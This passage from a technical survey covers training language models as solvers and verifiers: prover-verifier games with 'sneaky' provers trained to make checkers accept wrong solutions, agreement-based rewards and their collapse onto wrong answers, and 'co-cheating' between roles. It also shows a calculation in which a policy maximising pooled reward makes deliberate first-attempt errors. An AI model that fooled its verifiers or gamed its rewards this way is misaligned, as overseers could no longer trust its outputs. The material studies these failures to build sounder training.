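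The prover's reward $r(v, q)$ depends on this score and on whether the solution fits the role. The value of $q$ is 1 for a correct solution from the helpful prover or a wrong one from the sneaky prover, and 0 otherwise. The theory places two conditions on the reward:

$$r(v_1, 1) > r(v_2, 0) \ \text{ for all } v_1, v_2, \qquad r(v_1, 1) > r(v_2, 1) \ \text{ whenever } v_1 > v_2.$$

A prover must earn more for any solution that fits its role than for any that does not, and among solutions that fit, it must earn more for a more convincing one. A simple reward that does this is $1 + v$ for a solution that fits, where $v$ is the verifier's score, and 0 for one that does not. A helpful prover then earns 1.1 for a correct solution with a score of 0.1 and nothing for a wrong solution with a score of 0.9. A sneaky prover would earn 1.9 for that wrong solution.

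Kirchner and colleagues prove that the verifier-leading equilibria of this game are exactly the complete and sound outcomes. Completeness is stricter than in the original game because the helpful prover must solve every problem correctly and convince the verifier. Soundness still means that no prover can get the verifier to accept a wrong solution.

The harder half of the proof starts from an equilibrium. A verifier that judged every solution perfectly would have zero loss, so the verifier's loss in equilibrium must also be zero. The helpful prover must give correct solutions, since otherwise it could raise its reward by switching to them. The verifier must fully accept these solutions, or its loss would be above zero. To prove soundness, suppose the verifier would give some wrong solution a score above 0. Because the verifier's loss is zero, the sneaky prover's current solution to that problem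 is either correct or has a score of 0. The sneaky prover would earn more by submitting the wrong solution instead, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

The theorem assumes that the prover can be any function from problems to solutions. Such a prover can always find a correct solution in its helpful role, and in its sneaky role it can find any wrong solution that the verifier would accept. No language model can do either, and if the model overlooks a weakness in the verifier, training provides no signal to correct it. The proof also assumes that a perfect verifier is available, but in practice the game is played because the verifier is limited. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that real models differ from the theorem's provers and that training is not guaranteed to find the equilibrium.

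### Accuracy, robustness and human checking

In each round of training, the verifier learns first, from equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions by the starting model and the provers of earlier rounds. The provers then train against the new verifier by reinforcement learning. Both models return to their original weights at the start of each round, so progress carries over only through the verifier's training examples, which include wrong solutions that fooled it in earlier rounds.

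The reward that worked best violated the first condition of the theorem. It gave −1 to every solution with a below-average score, whether or not the solution fitted the prover's role, so a correct but unconvincing solution could earn less than a wrong one. A reward that met both conditions worked worse. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that under this reward the helpful and sneaky provers quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could recognise the author instead of finding the mistake. They trained a very small model to guess which prover had written a solution. Its guesses stayed accurate throughout training under the reward that met both conditions, but under the reward that worked best they started accurate and were close to chance in the last round. The theory does not cover this problem, because a verifier that could be fooled by a change of style would not be in equilibrium.

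To measure robustness, Kirchner and colleagues trained new provers solely in the sneaky role, using three different rewards. Verifiers whose initial training used about a hundredth as much computing power as the prover's withstood all three attacks after the first round, within a limit of 8,000 training steps. Verifiers trained with a thousandth as much remained vulnerable to two of the attacks until the last of the five rounds. Larger verifiers and later rounds made attacks harder, but no finite set of attacks can establish soundness, which is a claim about every possible prover.

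*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives an idea of how a present-day verifier does without such training. The experiment had Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 defend a wrong answer to each of 198 difficult science questions, in an exchange of up to 12 rounds with the smaller Haiku 4.5. Haiku accepted the wrong answer 12 times (6.1%). When Sonnet was also told that its opponent was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18 wrong answers (9.1%), a difference that could be due to chance. Sonnet had no opportunity to learn from its failures, so a trained attacker might do better.

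Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 human contractors 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was correct, and collected about 16,000 judgements. The contractors became slower and less accurate as the model was trained further for correct answers alone. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that they made nearly twice as many errors on its solutions as on those of a less optimised model. But the helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge from round to round, and by the end were as legible as the starting model's.

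The paper's abstract also states that people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions over the rounds. The evidence for this is much weaker. It comes from a pilot study with ten contractors, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

When trained for legibility, the helpful prover gained about half as much accuracy as the model trained only for correctness, a shortfall that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives accuracies of 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the other model. This may be because the helpful prover has to work out the answer and explain it to the verifier in the same text, and rough work that helps a model find an answer may not present it well.

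### Separating solving from explaining

Kim and Lee therefore divide the work between two models. They first train a solver only to give correct answers, then freeze it. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's work in a form the verifier can check. The faithful translator must keep the solver's final answer, while a sneaky translator is given the true answer so that it can avoid it and argue for a wrong one.

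With this change, completeness requires the verifier to accept the faithful translation whenever the solver's answer is correct, but no longer requires the solver to be correct on every problem. Kim and Lee prove that the verifier-leading equilibria of this decoupled game are exactly the outcomes that are complete, sound and faithful. Their theorem guarantees correct checks but not correct answers, which is half of what a unique equilibrium was supposed to deliver. This target is more realistic, because a model can have good reason to write a checkable solution to an easy problem even if it fails on a hard one.

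They tested the idea with older open-weight models, using Llama-2 (7 billion parameters) for the solver and the translators and Qwen2 (1.5 billion) for the verifier. The table gives accuracy on 1,024 grade-school problems.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| **Before training** | 9.6% |
| **Solver trained for correctness** | 57.0% |
| **Solver with faithful translator** | 56.9% |
| **Ordinary prover-verifier game** | 22.3% |

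The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the legibility tax almost disappeared. But a translator that copies the answer preserves accuracy however badly it explains the solution. It matters more whether the explanations are easier to check, and there is little evidence that they are. The sneaky translator needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, which suggests the verifier had become more robust. Kim and Lee also observed that the translations became shorter and better structured, but did not test them on people.

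The 22.3% probably overstates how much the ordinary game reduces accuracy. It is 35 points below the trained solver, compared with 20 points in the OpenAI experiment. Kim and Lee's prover could not reason before writing its proof, and they name this as another possible main cause of its low accuracy.

### What an opponent adds

The sneaky role matters most once the solver is good. Under SPOC's rewards, always accepting is a best response to a solver that makes no mistakes. But in Kirchner and colleagues' game, a verifier that always accepts misjudges every solution from a successful sneaky prover, and these make up about half of the solutions it checks.

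The imperfect verifier from the earlier example accepts 80% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones. If the solver is right 90% of the time and supplies all the solutions, the verifier is right 78% of the time when it follows its judgement and 90% when it accepts everything. If a sneaky prover that is always wrong supplies half of the solutions instead, only 45% of all solutions are correct. A verifier rewarded for accuracy then does best by following its judgement, which is right 69% of the time, compared with 45% for always accepting and 55% for always rejecting.

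Subgame perfection ruled out "always accept" by requiring the verifier to respond optimally to wrong solutions even if it never received any. A sneaky prover submits wrong solutions, so ordinary rewards can also rule out "always accept". An archive of wrong solutions could provide them too, but it would not adapt to the verifier, whereas a sneaky prover searches for the mistakes that the current verifier accepts.

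An idealised model in *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) applies the same logic to needless rejection. A generator must answer from documents that another model finds, or abstain if they seem insufficient. The sneaky searcher is rewarded for supplying sufficient evidence that is so hard to use that the generator wrongly abstains. In equilibrium, it always picks the hardest evidence that is still sufficient, and this largely determines how much the generator will accept.

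A verifier also needs helpful provers, because one that met only sneaky provers could reject everything. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game*, found signs of this in a game with the roles reversed, where the solver received criticism of its solution and had to decide whether to revise it. A helpful critic pointed out real errors in wrong solutions, and a misleading critic invented errors in correct ones. After the model trained with both critics, asking it to recheck its work raised its accuracy on a set of 500 competition problems by 1.4 percentage points. Without the misleading critic, rechecking lowered accuracy by 0.5 points, and without the helpful critic, by 3 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that a solver with only one kind of critic learns either to rely on it too much or to ignore it. The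 largest difference, between training with both critics and training without the helpful one, is only 22 problems, so the result is suggestive at best.

### When the roles share weights

In the experiments of Kirchner and colleagues, the helpful and sneaky provers share weights, while the verifier has its own. Even this partial sharing may have done harm, since the helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, while the sneaky prover was learning to give wrong answers.

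The relative size of the models also mattered. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become more robust over the rounds, and the solutions became hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause, but they suspect that a prover of similar ability can more easily predict the verifier's mistakes. With a shared policy, the prover and verifier would be the same size.

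Opposing models can make progress even when they are the same size. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SPC*, trained two copies of a 7-billion-weight model against each other. One copy inserted errors into correct steps of mathematical solutions, and the other tried to detect them. The winner received a reward of 1 and the loser −1. To check that each inserted error was real, another model tried several times to finish the solution from the altered step and from the original one. The error counted only if every attempt from the altered step failed and at least three quarters of those from the original step succeeded. During training, the critic's accuracy on a standard test of error detection rose from 70.8% to 77.7%. However, the copies had separate weights, so updating one did not change the other.

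Two experiments come closer to putting all the roles into one model, but neither is a full prover-verifier game. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), a shared policy both writes prompts meant to elicit harmful answers and responds to them. If every prompt were harmful, the responding role could succeed by refusing everything, so the attacking role also rewrites harmless requests to look suspicious. A verifier that rejects every solution presents a similar problem and has a similar remedy, but this game trains a model to be safe, and no role solves a problem or checks a solution.

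The other experiment, in *Perturb, Repair, Verify* (Huang, Du and Snoek, 2026), does include a verifier. It used one model, which can process images and text, in three roles. In the first, the model changes a detail in an accurate caption, such as turning four divers into five. As the verifier, it judges whether the altered caption fits the image and explains why. In the third, it uses this explanation to repair the caption, and the verifier judges the result. The first role earns a reward when the verifier accepts the altered caption or rejects the repair, and the repairing role earns one mainly when the verifier accepts the repair.

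The verifier receives no reward, and its behaviour changes only because it shares weights with the other two roles. Even so, the model's average score on four tests of matching captions to images rose from 83.2 to 86.9. Training on a fixed set of altered captions raised it only to 85.0, which supports the case for an opponent that adapts. Freezing the verifier during training gave 85.1. Giving each role a small set of its own weights, in addition to the shared ones, gave 86.4, which is too close to 86.9 to show that complete sharing is better.

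These gains did not extend to every kind of checking. On ViVerBench, a separate test for visual verifiers, the score fell from 55.2 to 53.0. The theorems about prover-verifier games don't apply here, because they require the verifier's reward to depend on the truth. In this experiment the verdicts determine the other roles' rewards but are not graded, and Huang and colleagues warn that such a verifier can reinforce its own perceptual mistakes.

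## The case for using agreement in place of an answer key

The prover-verifier games still need an answer key to grade the verifier, and many tasks don't have one. Labels are expensive to collect, and Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026) note in *Co-RL* that they become scarcer as models approach the limit of what people can reliably judge. Some researchers therefore reward a model for agreeing with itself or with another model.

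The simplest method is to take a vote. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), a 2025 method that later work uses as a baseline, the model answers each problem many times, often 64, and the most common answer serves as the answer key. Answers that match it get a reward of 1, and all others get 0.

### Why a wrong answer can be just as stable

Suppose the solver and the verifier each work out an answer to the 2009 problem, and each earns a reward of 1 if their answers match. To keep the table small, assume the only possible answers are 41, which is correct, and 1, which is wrong.

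| | Verifier's answer is 41 | Verifier's answer is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Solver's answer is 41** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Solver's answer is 1** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Apart from the labels, this is the table for two drivers choosing a side of the road, so it has the same three equilibria: both roles always answer 41, both always answer 1, or both toss a coin. Swapping the labels 41 and 1 leaves the payoffs unchanged, so the payoffs alone cannot single out the correct answer.

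The remedies from the other two approaches don't work here. Under SPOC's rewards, even an occasional wrong solution makes "always accept" worse than judging correctly. But when agreement is rewarded, if the verifier answers 41 in 5% of cases and 1 in the rest, the solver still earns 0.95 by answering 1 and only 0.05 by answering 41. Letting the verifier commit first doesn't help either, because it gets the full reward whichever answer it picks. With ten possible answers, there are ten equilibria in which both roles always give the same answer, and nine of those answers are wrong.

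### Paying people to agree

Economists have studied the same problem in people. Peer prediction is a family of methods that pay people for honest reports nobody can check, such as product reviews. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposed the method, which scores each rater by how well their report predicts another rater's.

Suppose a product is popular enough that a rater who likes it thinks another rater has a 90% chance of liking it, and a rater who dislikes it still puts that chance at 70%. If raters were paid only for agreeing, the second rater would be tempted to say "good", because most other people will. Miller and colleagues instead convert each report into the forecast it implies about another rater, here 90% for "good" and 70% for "bad". They then apply a proper scoring rule, which pays the most on average when the forecast matches what the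 rater believes. One such rule deducts the squared error of the forecast. Under that rule, the rater who dislikes the product expects to lose 0.21 by being honest and 0.25 by lying.

This makes honesty a Nash equilibrium, but only because the other raters are honest too. If everyone else always says "good", a rater loses 0.01 by saying "good" too and 0.09 by saying "bad", so always saying "good" is another equilibrium. The reports then contain no information, yet every rater loses less than under honesty. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) describes such uninformative equilibria as a long-standing concern in the field.

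One repair, from Prelec (2004), *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, rewards answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted, so a person with a minority view can still do best by stating it. Other repairs use many tasks at once. A typical one pays two raters for agreeing about the same product and subtracts the agreement between their reports on different products, so always saying "good" earns nothing. *Informed Truthfulness* gives a mechanism in which no equilibrium pays more than honesty and uninformative reports pay strictly less.

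Even with these repairs, two raters who both swap "good" and "bad" agree exactly as often as two honest ones, and the definition of truthfulness in *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* (2016) makes an exception for this case. The guarantees also assume that each rater follows the same rule on every task. The usual version, set out in *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021), further assumes that the tasks are drawn independently from one distribution. A language model may violate these assumptions, for example by being reliable on most algebra but consistently wrong about which numbers are prime.

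More fundamentally, peer prediction elicits what people have observed or believe, which may be false. If the solver and the verifier both believe 2009 is prime, they can report honestly, agree, and still be wrong.

### Whether the truth has a head start

Defenders of agreement rewards can accept all this and reply that the model already has some ability when this training begins. Wrong answers tend to scatter because there are many ways to get a problem wrong, while different correct solutions end in the same answer. Suppose 30% of a model's answers to the 2009 problem are 41 and no other answer has more than 5%. A vote among 64 answers will then almost always pick 41, and training can raise the 30% towards 100% without a key. As in the stag hunt, which equilibrium is reached depends on the starting point.

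Hwang and Hwang (2026) analyse this process in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* Let $p_i$ be the probability that the model gives answer $i$, and let the reward for that answer be the chance that another sample agrees with it, which is also $p_i$. For one idealised form of the training update, their equations imply that any two answers $i$ and $j$ satisfy

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i - p_j.$$

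The more common answer gains on the less common one, and it gains faster as its lead grows. If the correct answer 41 starts at 30% and the wrong answer 1 starts at 35%, training will eliminate 41. Hwang and Hwang prove that when little else keeps the answers varied, almost every starting point leads to whichever answer was most common at first. The defenders' reply therefore holds for only some problems, and nobody can tell which ones without an answer key.

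*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more optimistic account. It assumes that the reward for a response is the logarithm of the probability the model itself assigns to it. With the strength of the reward set to 1, an ideal round of training squares every probability and rescales them to sum to 1. If three responses start with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, these become about 66%, 24% and 11% after one round and 87%, 11% and 2% after two.

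Their main quantity is the average inverse probability of the model's favourite response,

$$\kappa = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\pi(y^* \mid x)}\right],$$

where $\pi(y^* \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives its favourite response $y^*$ to problem $x$. If the model spreads its probability evenly over a thousand responses, $\kappa$ is 1,000. If it gives one response 90%, $\kappa$ is about 1.1. Fu and colleagues prove that when $\kappa$ is large compared with the number of training samples, a single round can leave the favourite at or below 50%. Over repeated rounds, however, the influence of the starting $\kappa$ shrinks exponentially, and the remaining error falls roughly with the square root of the number of samples.

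The proof assumes that the class of available models contains the ideal result, that the most likely response always keeps some minimum probability, and that it stays ahead of the runner-up by a fixed margin. Neither the assumptions nor the conclusion is about whether that response is correct. In this theory, a "poor" starting model is one without a clear most likely response. A model that answers 1 to the 2009 problem nine times out of ten counts as an excellent starting point, and training will make that answer even more likely. The theory explains how self-rewarding concentrates probability on the response a model already prefers, which improves its answers only where that response was already right.

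Encouraging variety might prevent a premature decision. Hwang and Hwang do this by adding a pull towards giving all answers equal probability. With ten possible answers, only policies concentrated on one answer are stable when the pull's weight is below 0.1, and only equal probability for all answers is stable above about 0.28. Between these values, the outcome depends on the starting point. Because a pull that treats all answers alike never changes their order, it can keep a correct minority answer from disappearing but cannot make it the majority.

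Their experiment with TTRL shows that rewarding agreement can raise accuracy while making answers less varied. They trained a 1.5-billion-weight model on 128 competition problems, chosen so that its most common answer was initially wrong on half of them. Ordinary TTRL raised the accuracy of a single attempt from 35.4% to 48.1% without an answer key, but it also made the model repeat one answer almost exclusively on most problems. A bonus for rare answers prevented this at close to the strength the theory predicted, but left single-attempt accuracy at 36.5%. With the bonus, 71.0% of the problems had at least one correct answer among 32 attempts, compared with 56.1% without it.

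The lost answers matter if something else can recognise them. When a separate grading model picked the best of 32 attempts, its choice was correct 60.3% of the time for the untrained model, 52.6% after ordinary TTRL, and 56.9% after TTRL with the bonus.

### A verifier trained on votes

To overturn a wrong majority, training needs a signal that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. *CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan et al., 2026) tries to get that signal from the model's own checks.

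They first trained a 1.7-billion-weight model with TTRL to measure how voting deteriorates. About 95% of the rewards initially matched those a true key would have given, but this fell to about 80%. The answers that won the vote stayed correct on only about 70% of problems. The rewards can be more accurate than the votes at first because a wrong answer that loses the vote still rightly earns 0. Suppose 10 of 64 answers repeat one mistake, 4 are correct and 50 contain various other mistakes. A wrong answer wins the vote, but 50 of the 64 rewards are still right. Once training has made 60 of the 64 answers repeat the winning mistake, at most 4 rewards can be right.

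In CoVerRL, one model is both solver and verifier. It answers each problem 32 times, and the most common answer becomes a provisional label. The verifier then judges up to eight of the solutions with that answer, and the problem stays in training only if the verifier accepts more than half of them. The solver gets a reward for matching the label. The verifier gets a reward for accepting solutions with the most common answer and rejecting solutions with the rarest, and it is given equal numbers of the two. After each rejection, the model also practises revising the solution.

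These rewards still allow wrong equilibria. If the model always gives the same wrong answer to a problem and always accepts it, the problem passes the filter and neither role can gain by changing. When the vote is wrong, the rarest answer may be the correct one, and the verifier then earns its reward for rejecting it. The method relies on the verifier generalising from problems where the vote is right. It can learn from these what a sound solution looks like, and may then recognise an unsound one that most of the samples share.

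This happened to some extent. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the share of wrong answers that the verifier filtered out rose from about 22% to nearly 50%, while it discarded only about 5% of correct ones. The accuracy of the provisional labels rose from 75% to 88%, and more than 90% of the rewards stayed correct. The table gives average accuracy on four tests after the model had checked and possibly revised its answers.

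| Model | TTRL | CoVerRL |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-1.7B** | 33.0% | 38.7% |
| **Llama-3.2-3B** | 29.4% | 35.3% |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | 41.1% | 45.8% |

Pan and colleagues also report that the share of correct verdicts on MATH500 rose from 54.0% to 86.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. Part of this rise comes from the base rate. The trained solver's first attempts were correct 76.8% of the time, so a verifier that accepted every answer would have scored about 77%. On the much harder AIME24, only 14.6% of the same model's first attempts were correct. Rejecting every answer would have scored about 85%, but the trained verifier scored 58.8%. The other two models also scored lower on AIME24 than they would have by rejecting every answer. The verifier is therefore weakest on hard problems, where the vote is most likely to be wrong.

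Training the verifier seems necessary. When Pan and colleagues froze the verifier in the smallest model, 64.6% of first attempts on MATH500 were correct, about the same as with TTRL and below the full method's 69.0%. Training on votes can also fail outright. In a variant that used a different training algorithm and did not balance the two kinds of verdict, the verifier learned to reject everything, as in RL Tango, and the solver's accuracy then collapsed too.

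### A few labels and many checks

*Sci-CoE* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026) still uses some labels. A single model writes solutions to science questions and also acts as the verifier, writing several checks in plain language, such as a test of the physical units or a calculation that works backwards from the answer. A frozen model with 235 billion weights applies every check to every solution.

In the first stage, He and colleagues use 4,000 questions with known answers. The solver earns a reward for correct solutions. A check earns more the more wrong solutions it rejects, but is penalised in proportion if it also rejects a correct one. The second stage uses up to 30,000 questions without known answers, and a solution's reward is the share of checks it passes. Solutions that pass at least 80% of the checks are then treated as correct when grading the checks.

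A reward for agreement alone would favour trivial checks. Almost every solution passes a test of whether the answer has the right format, so the roles agree, but the solver learns nothing because every solution earns the same reward. He and colleagues use an embedding model to turn each check into a vector, a list of numbers representing its meaning. A check earns extra reward if its vector is close to the average of its group, which discourages irrelevant checks, and if it points in a different direction from the others.

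Variety matters because repeated checks help only if they make different mistakes. If each of $M$ checks errs with probability $e$ and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, the variance of the average verdict is

$$\frac{e(1-e)}{M}\left[1 + (M-1)\rho\right].$$

If each check has a 20% error rate, the standard deviation is 0.40 for one check and 0.10 for the average of 16 independent checks. If the checks' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the average is still 0.29. The extra reward measures how much the checks differ in meaning, but two very different checks can miss the same mistake, especially when one frozen model carries out both.

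Qwen3-8B rose from 61.6% to 65.7% on GPQA-Diamond, a gain of eight questions out of 198, and from 63.2% to 64.3% on the far larger MMLU-Pro test. When He and colleagues skipped the labelled stage, the model did much worse than with both stages and fell below its untrained score on several tests, so agreement could extend what the labels had taught but not replace them. *JURY-RL* gets its outside evidence from the proof checker Lean instead, and rewards the most common answer only if Lean verifies it.

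### Errors in common

Two roles that learn from the same material can acquire the same mistakes. *False Frontiers* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this in Dr. Zero, a system that generates its own training questions. One role reads a document and writes a question with a provisional answer. The solver answers the question five times without the document and trains on the provisional answer. The question-writer gets the highest reward when exactly one of the five responses matches the provisional answer, and no reward when all or none do, which favours questions that are difficult but not impossible for the solver.

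The researchers saved these exchanges and later had GPT-6 Astra check them against the documents. They counted how often the solver matched a provisional answer that was wrong. This false agreement was at most 0.4% in the first of three rounds, but by the third it had reached 6.1% for a model with 4 billion weights and 8.8% for one with 9 billion. Correct responses that lost reward because of a wrong provisional answer became rarer over the same period, so the solver was increasingly repeating the question-writer's errors instead of contradicting them. Chen, Li and colleagues call this co-cheating, though they do not suggest that the roles coordinate on purpose.

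Their remedy, CrossFit, splits the documents in half and trains an extra solver on each half. Each solver then answers questions from the half it did not train on, and its answers determine the question-writer's reward. A solver can still learn a wrong answer, but it no longer evaluates questions from the same document. They compared this with a filter that runs the model on each question six times, three of them with the document, and keeps only questions with consistent answers.

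| False agreement in round 3 | 4B model | 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| **Dr. Zero** | 6.1% | 8.8% |
| **Consistency filter** | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| **CrossFit** | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| **Both** | 2.0% | 1.7% |

CrossFit also raised average accuracy on seven search tests from 40.0% to 48.8% for the smaller model and from 42.8% to 51.2% for the larger one. Further tests showed that the improvement came from separating the documents. Adding an extra solver trained on the same documents did not reduce false agreement, and splitting the questions at random helped only a little, because questions from one document could end up in both halves.

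CrossFit can't remove mistakes that both solvers made before this training began. Yang and colleagues address these in Co-RL by training two models that don't share weights. Each model answers the same problem 12 times, and its answers earn reward for matching the other model's majority answer. If the models come from different developers, their mistakes should overlap less.

They analyse a simplified case with one correct and one wrong answer. A model rewarded by its own votes converges to the correct answer if it starts with a probability above one half of giving it. Two models that reward each other both converge to the correct answer if their starting probabilities satisfy

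$$p_A + p_B > 1,$$

and both converge to the wrong one if the sum is below 1. Suppose model A is right 90% of the time on half of the problems and 20% on the rest, while model B has the opposite strengths. Alone, each would end up correct on half of the problems. Together they would solve them all, because the probabilities always add up to 1.1.

Yang and colleagues describe this as enlarging the set of starting points from which both models become correct. By the same formula, it equally enlarges the set from which both become wrong. A model that starts at 60% would learn the correct answer on its own, but with a partner at 30% it learns the wrong one. Separate models correct each other only when the better one is further above 50% than the other is below it.

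In the experiments, the majority answers of paired models after training agreed on 79.8% of problems when both models came from the same family, and on 68.4% when they came from different families. Rephrasing the questions for one partner lowered agreement to 60.4%. With different families and rephrased questions combined, the four models gained between 3.0 and 7.9 percentage points on average over seven tests, and beat the best method based on a model's own signals by 0.8 to 2.0 points. Their averages were slightly higher than those of models trained with the true answers, although Qwen2.5-7B did better with the answer key on all three mathematics tests. Separate weights also made long training more stable. By the end, the two larger models scored about 22 points higher on MATH500 than the same models trained with TTRL, which had collapsed.

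Models from different developers still share many errors. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026) cites evidence from self-play without reference answers that judges from other model families also accept wrong answers that one judge model accepted.

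## Whether one shared model can be analysed as two players

The equilibrium arguments for all three kinds of reward assume that one role changes while the other stays fixed. But when the roles share one set of weights, a training update can change both at once. For example, an update that makes the verifier more lenient may also make the solver more careless. The definition of a Nash equilibrium does not cover such joint changes.

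Suppose, for example, that a toy model has a single adjustable weight $x$ between 0 and 1, and that the solver is correct with probability $x$ and the verifier with probability $1 - x$. Under Corr, the SPOC scheme that rewards each role for being correct, raising $x$ by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the solver's average reward and subtracts 0.1 from the verifier's. The two effects cancel, so training leaves $x$ where it started. The model never reaches the equilibrium in which both roles are always correct, because no value of $x$ produces it.

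A model with two weights, one for each role, would not have this problem. How closely a real model resembles this case depends partly on whether it can change its behaviour in one role without disturbing the other. It also depends on credit assignment, the choice of which outputs each reward makes more or less likely.

### What the context can separate

The usual reply to the difficulty is that a language model can behave differently in different contexts. Zhao and colleagues treat the solver and the verifier as two policies that happen to have the same weights, and give each its own objective. For each role, they write the best policy as

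$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \pi_0(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\eta}\right),$$

where $s$ is the context, $a$ is a possible output, $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $Q$ is the reward that the role can expect after that output, and $\eta$ is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The solver's version contains only the solver's expected reward, and the verifier's version only the verifier's. If the context ends with a solution and a request to assess it, the model can make the right verdict more likely without changing how it answers problems. Every combination of solver and verifier is then available, including those in which only one role has changed, and the ordinary test for an equilibrium applies.

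The formula assumes that a model's behaviour in one context does not limit its behaviour in another. This is roughly true of a large enough model that has had enough training in both roles. But developers share weights partly because they hope that training in checking will also improve solving, and the stronger this effect is, the less the two roles behave like separate players.

The rewards for the two roles may also push the same weights in opposite directions. *ACE-SQL* (2026) measures this in a model that turns questions into database queries. In one role the model picks the relevant columns of the database, and in the other it writes the query. Throughout training, the weight changes computed from the two rewards pointed in partly opposite directions in a high share of comparisons. Adding the changes together could make the model worse at both tasks. To address this, the paper uses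 PCGrad, which removes from each change the part that works against the other.

Neither of those roles judges answers, so a solver and a verifier may conflict more or less than those two roles do. Sharing weights may have been harmful in OpenAI's prover-verifier game, but it made almost no difference in the captioning game of Huang and colleagues.

This interference makes the equilibrium harder to reach but does not change which behaviour the rewards favour. *Soft-SVeRL* describes a more serious problem, gradient coupling, which arises when the verifier's verdict is the solver's reward. If the verifier is a separate model, the solver can raise its reward only by writing more of the solutions that the verifier already rates highly, but if the two share weights, an update can also raise the reward by making the verifier more lenient. Ordinary training does not favour better solutions over a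 more lenient verifier. Using an answer key instead of the verdict to reward the solver prevents this problem.

Chen and colleagues apply the two rewards at different times. In one version, they train the model first to verify and then to solve. In another, they alternate, and each verification phase uses answers from the solving phase just before it. These answers are fixed during verification, so the verifier's reward cannot encourage the solver to write answers that are easier to judge, but each phase still changes the weights that the other phase trained.

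### When the rewards are added together

A shared model cannot be analysed as two players, even with unlimited capacity, if training credits every output with the total reward of both roles. Training then optimises a single objective, and may lower one role's reward to increase the other's.

In a single round under Corr, this makes no difference. If the solver is correct with probability $p$ and the verifier with probability $q$, the total reward is $p + q$, which is highest when both are 1. Each role would also choose this outcome to maximise its own reward.

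Adding rewards can even help. In the stag hunt, two learners who each follow their own reward drift towards the hare if they start by choosing the stag 40% of the time. If both hunters choose the stag with probability $p$, a small increase in one hunter's probability changes that hunter's own reward at the rate $2p - 1$, which is negative at 0.4. It changes the total for both hunters at the rate $4p - 1$, which is positive. Learners credited with the total therefore drift towards the stag if they start above 25%. This holds whether or not the hunters share weights, so the difference comes from which reward each learner is credited with.

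In SPOC, however, the total is misleading when the model makes a second attempt at a problem. Zhao and colleagues define each role's return as its present reward plus its discounted later rewards. They do not work out what this implies for a response with two attempts, so the following calculation extends their analysis. Let $g$ be the discount factor per turn, where a turn is one solution and its verdict, and suppose that the verifier is always right.

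| | Solver | Verifier | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct at once** | $1$ | $1$ | $2$ |
| **Wrong first, right second** | $g$ | $1 + g$ | $1 + 2g$ |

A solver that maximises its own return prefers to be correct in the first turn if $g$ is below 1. At $g = 1$ it is indifferent, because a success in the second turn is worth as much as one in the first. So even with separate returns, the second turn adds an equilibrium unless later rewards are discounted.

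A policy that maximises the total makes the deliberate error whenever $1 + 2g$ exceeds 2, or equivalently when $g$ exceeds one half. With a discount of 0.9, the error raises the total from 2 to 2.8. The total rises because a wrong solution gives the verifier an extra verdict to get right, and the verifier's reward is added to the solver's. The same comparison applies at every later turn, so such a policy would keep making mistakes until the last turn allowed. It could also reach the same total by rejecting a correct solution and then solving the problem again, which gives the solver $1 + g$ and the verifier $g$.

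SPOC's training algorithms avoid this by crediting each message only with its own reward, which amounts to setting $g$ to zero. Under RLOO, a deliberately wrong first solution has a negative advantage whenever some of the other first solutions are correct, so the update makes it less likely even if a correct verdict and a correct solution follow. RAFT chooses a response by its final solution, but it also keeps a separate reward for each message, and an earlier wrong solution still gets a reward of 0.

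The disadvantage is that no message earns credit for helping later ones. A verdict that explains a mistake so well that the next attempt succeeds earns no more than a correct "no" with a useless explanation. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) instead accumulates discounted rewards across attempts, so that the model learns to take its earlier attempt into account. The paper also warns against rewarding only the improvement from one attempt to the next. Under that rule, a wrong program followed by a right one would earn 1, while two right programs would earn 0, so the model might learn to get its first attempt wrong.

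Pooling can also eliminate the training signal. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) proves this for training in which one output plays both roles and its two rewards are used in the same advantage calculation. In a zero-sum game, an output that receives 1 as one player receives −1 as the other. The two advantages apply to the same text and cancel, so the model learns nothing about strategy. SPOC avoids this because its solutions and verdicts are separate pieces of text.

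### Answers that are easy to reject

In the one-round calculation, the verifier's chance of being right did not depend on what the solver wrote. In practice some solutions are much easier to judge than others. Let $y$ be a solution to problem $x$, $v$ the verdict on it, and $r_v$ the verifier's reward. By a standard identity, the change of weights that most increases the average of $r_v$ is

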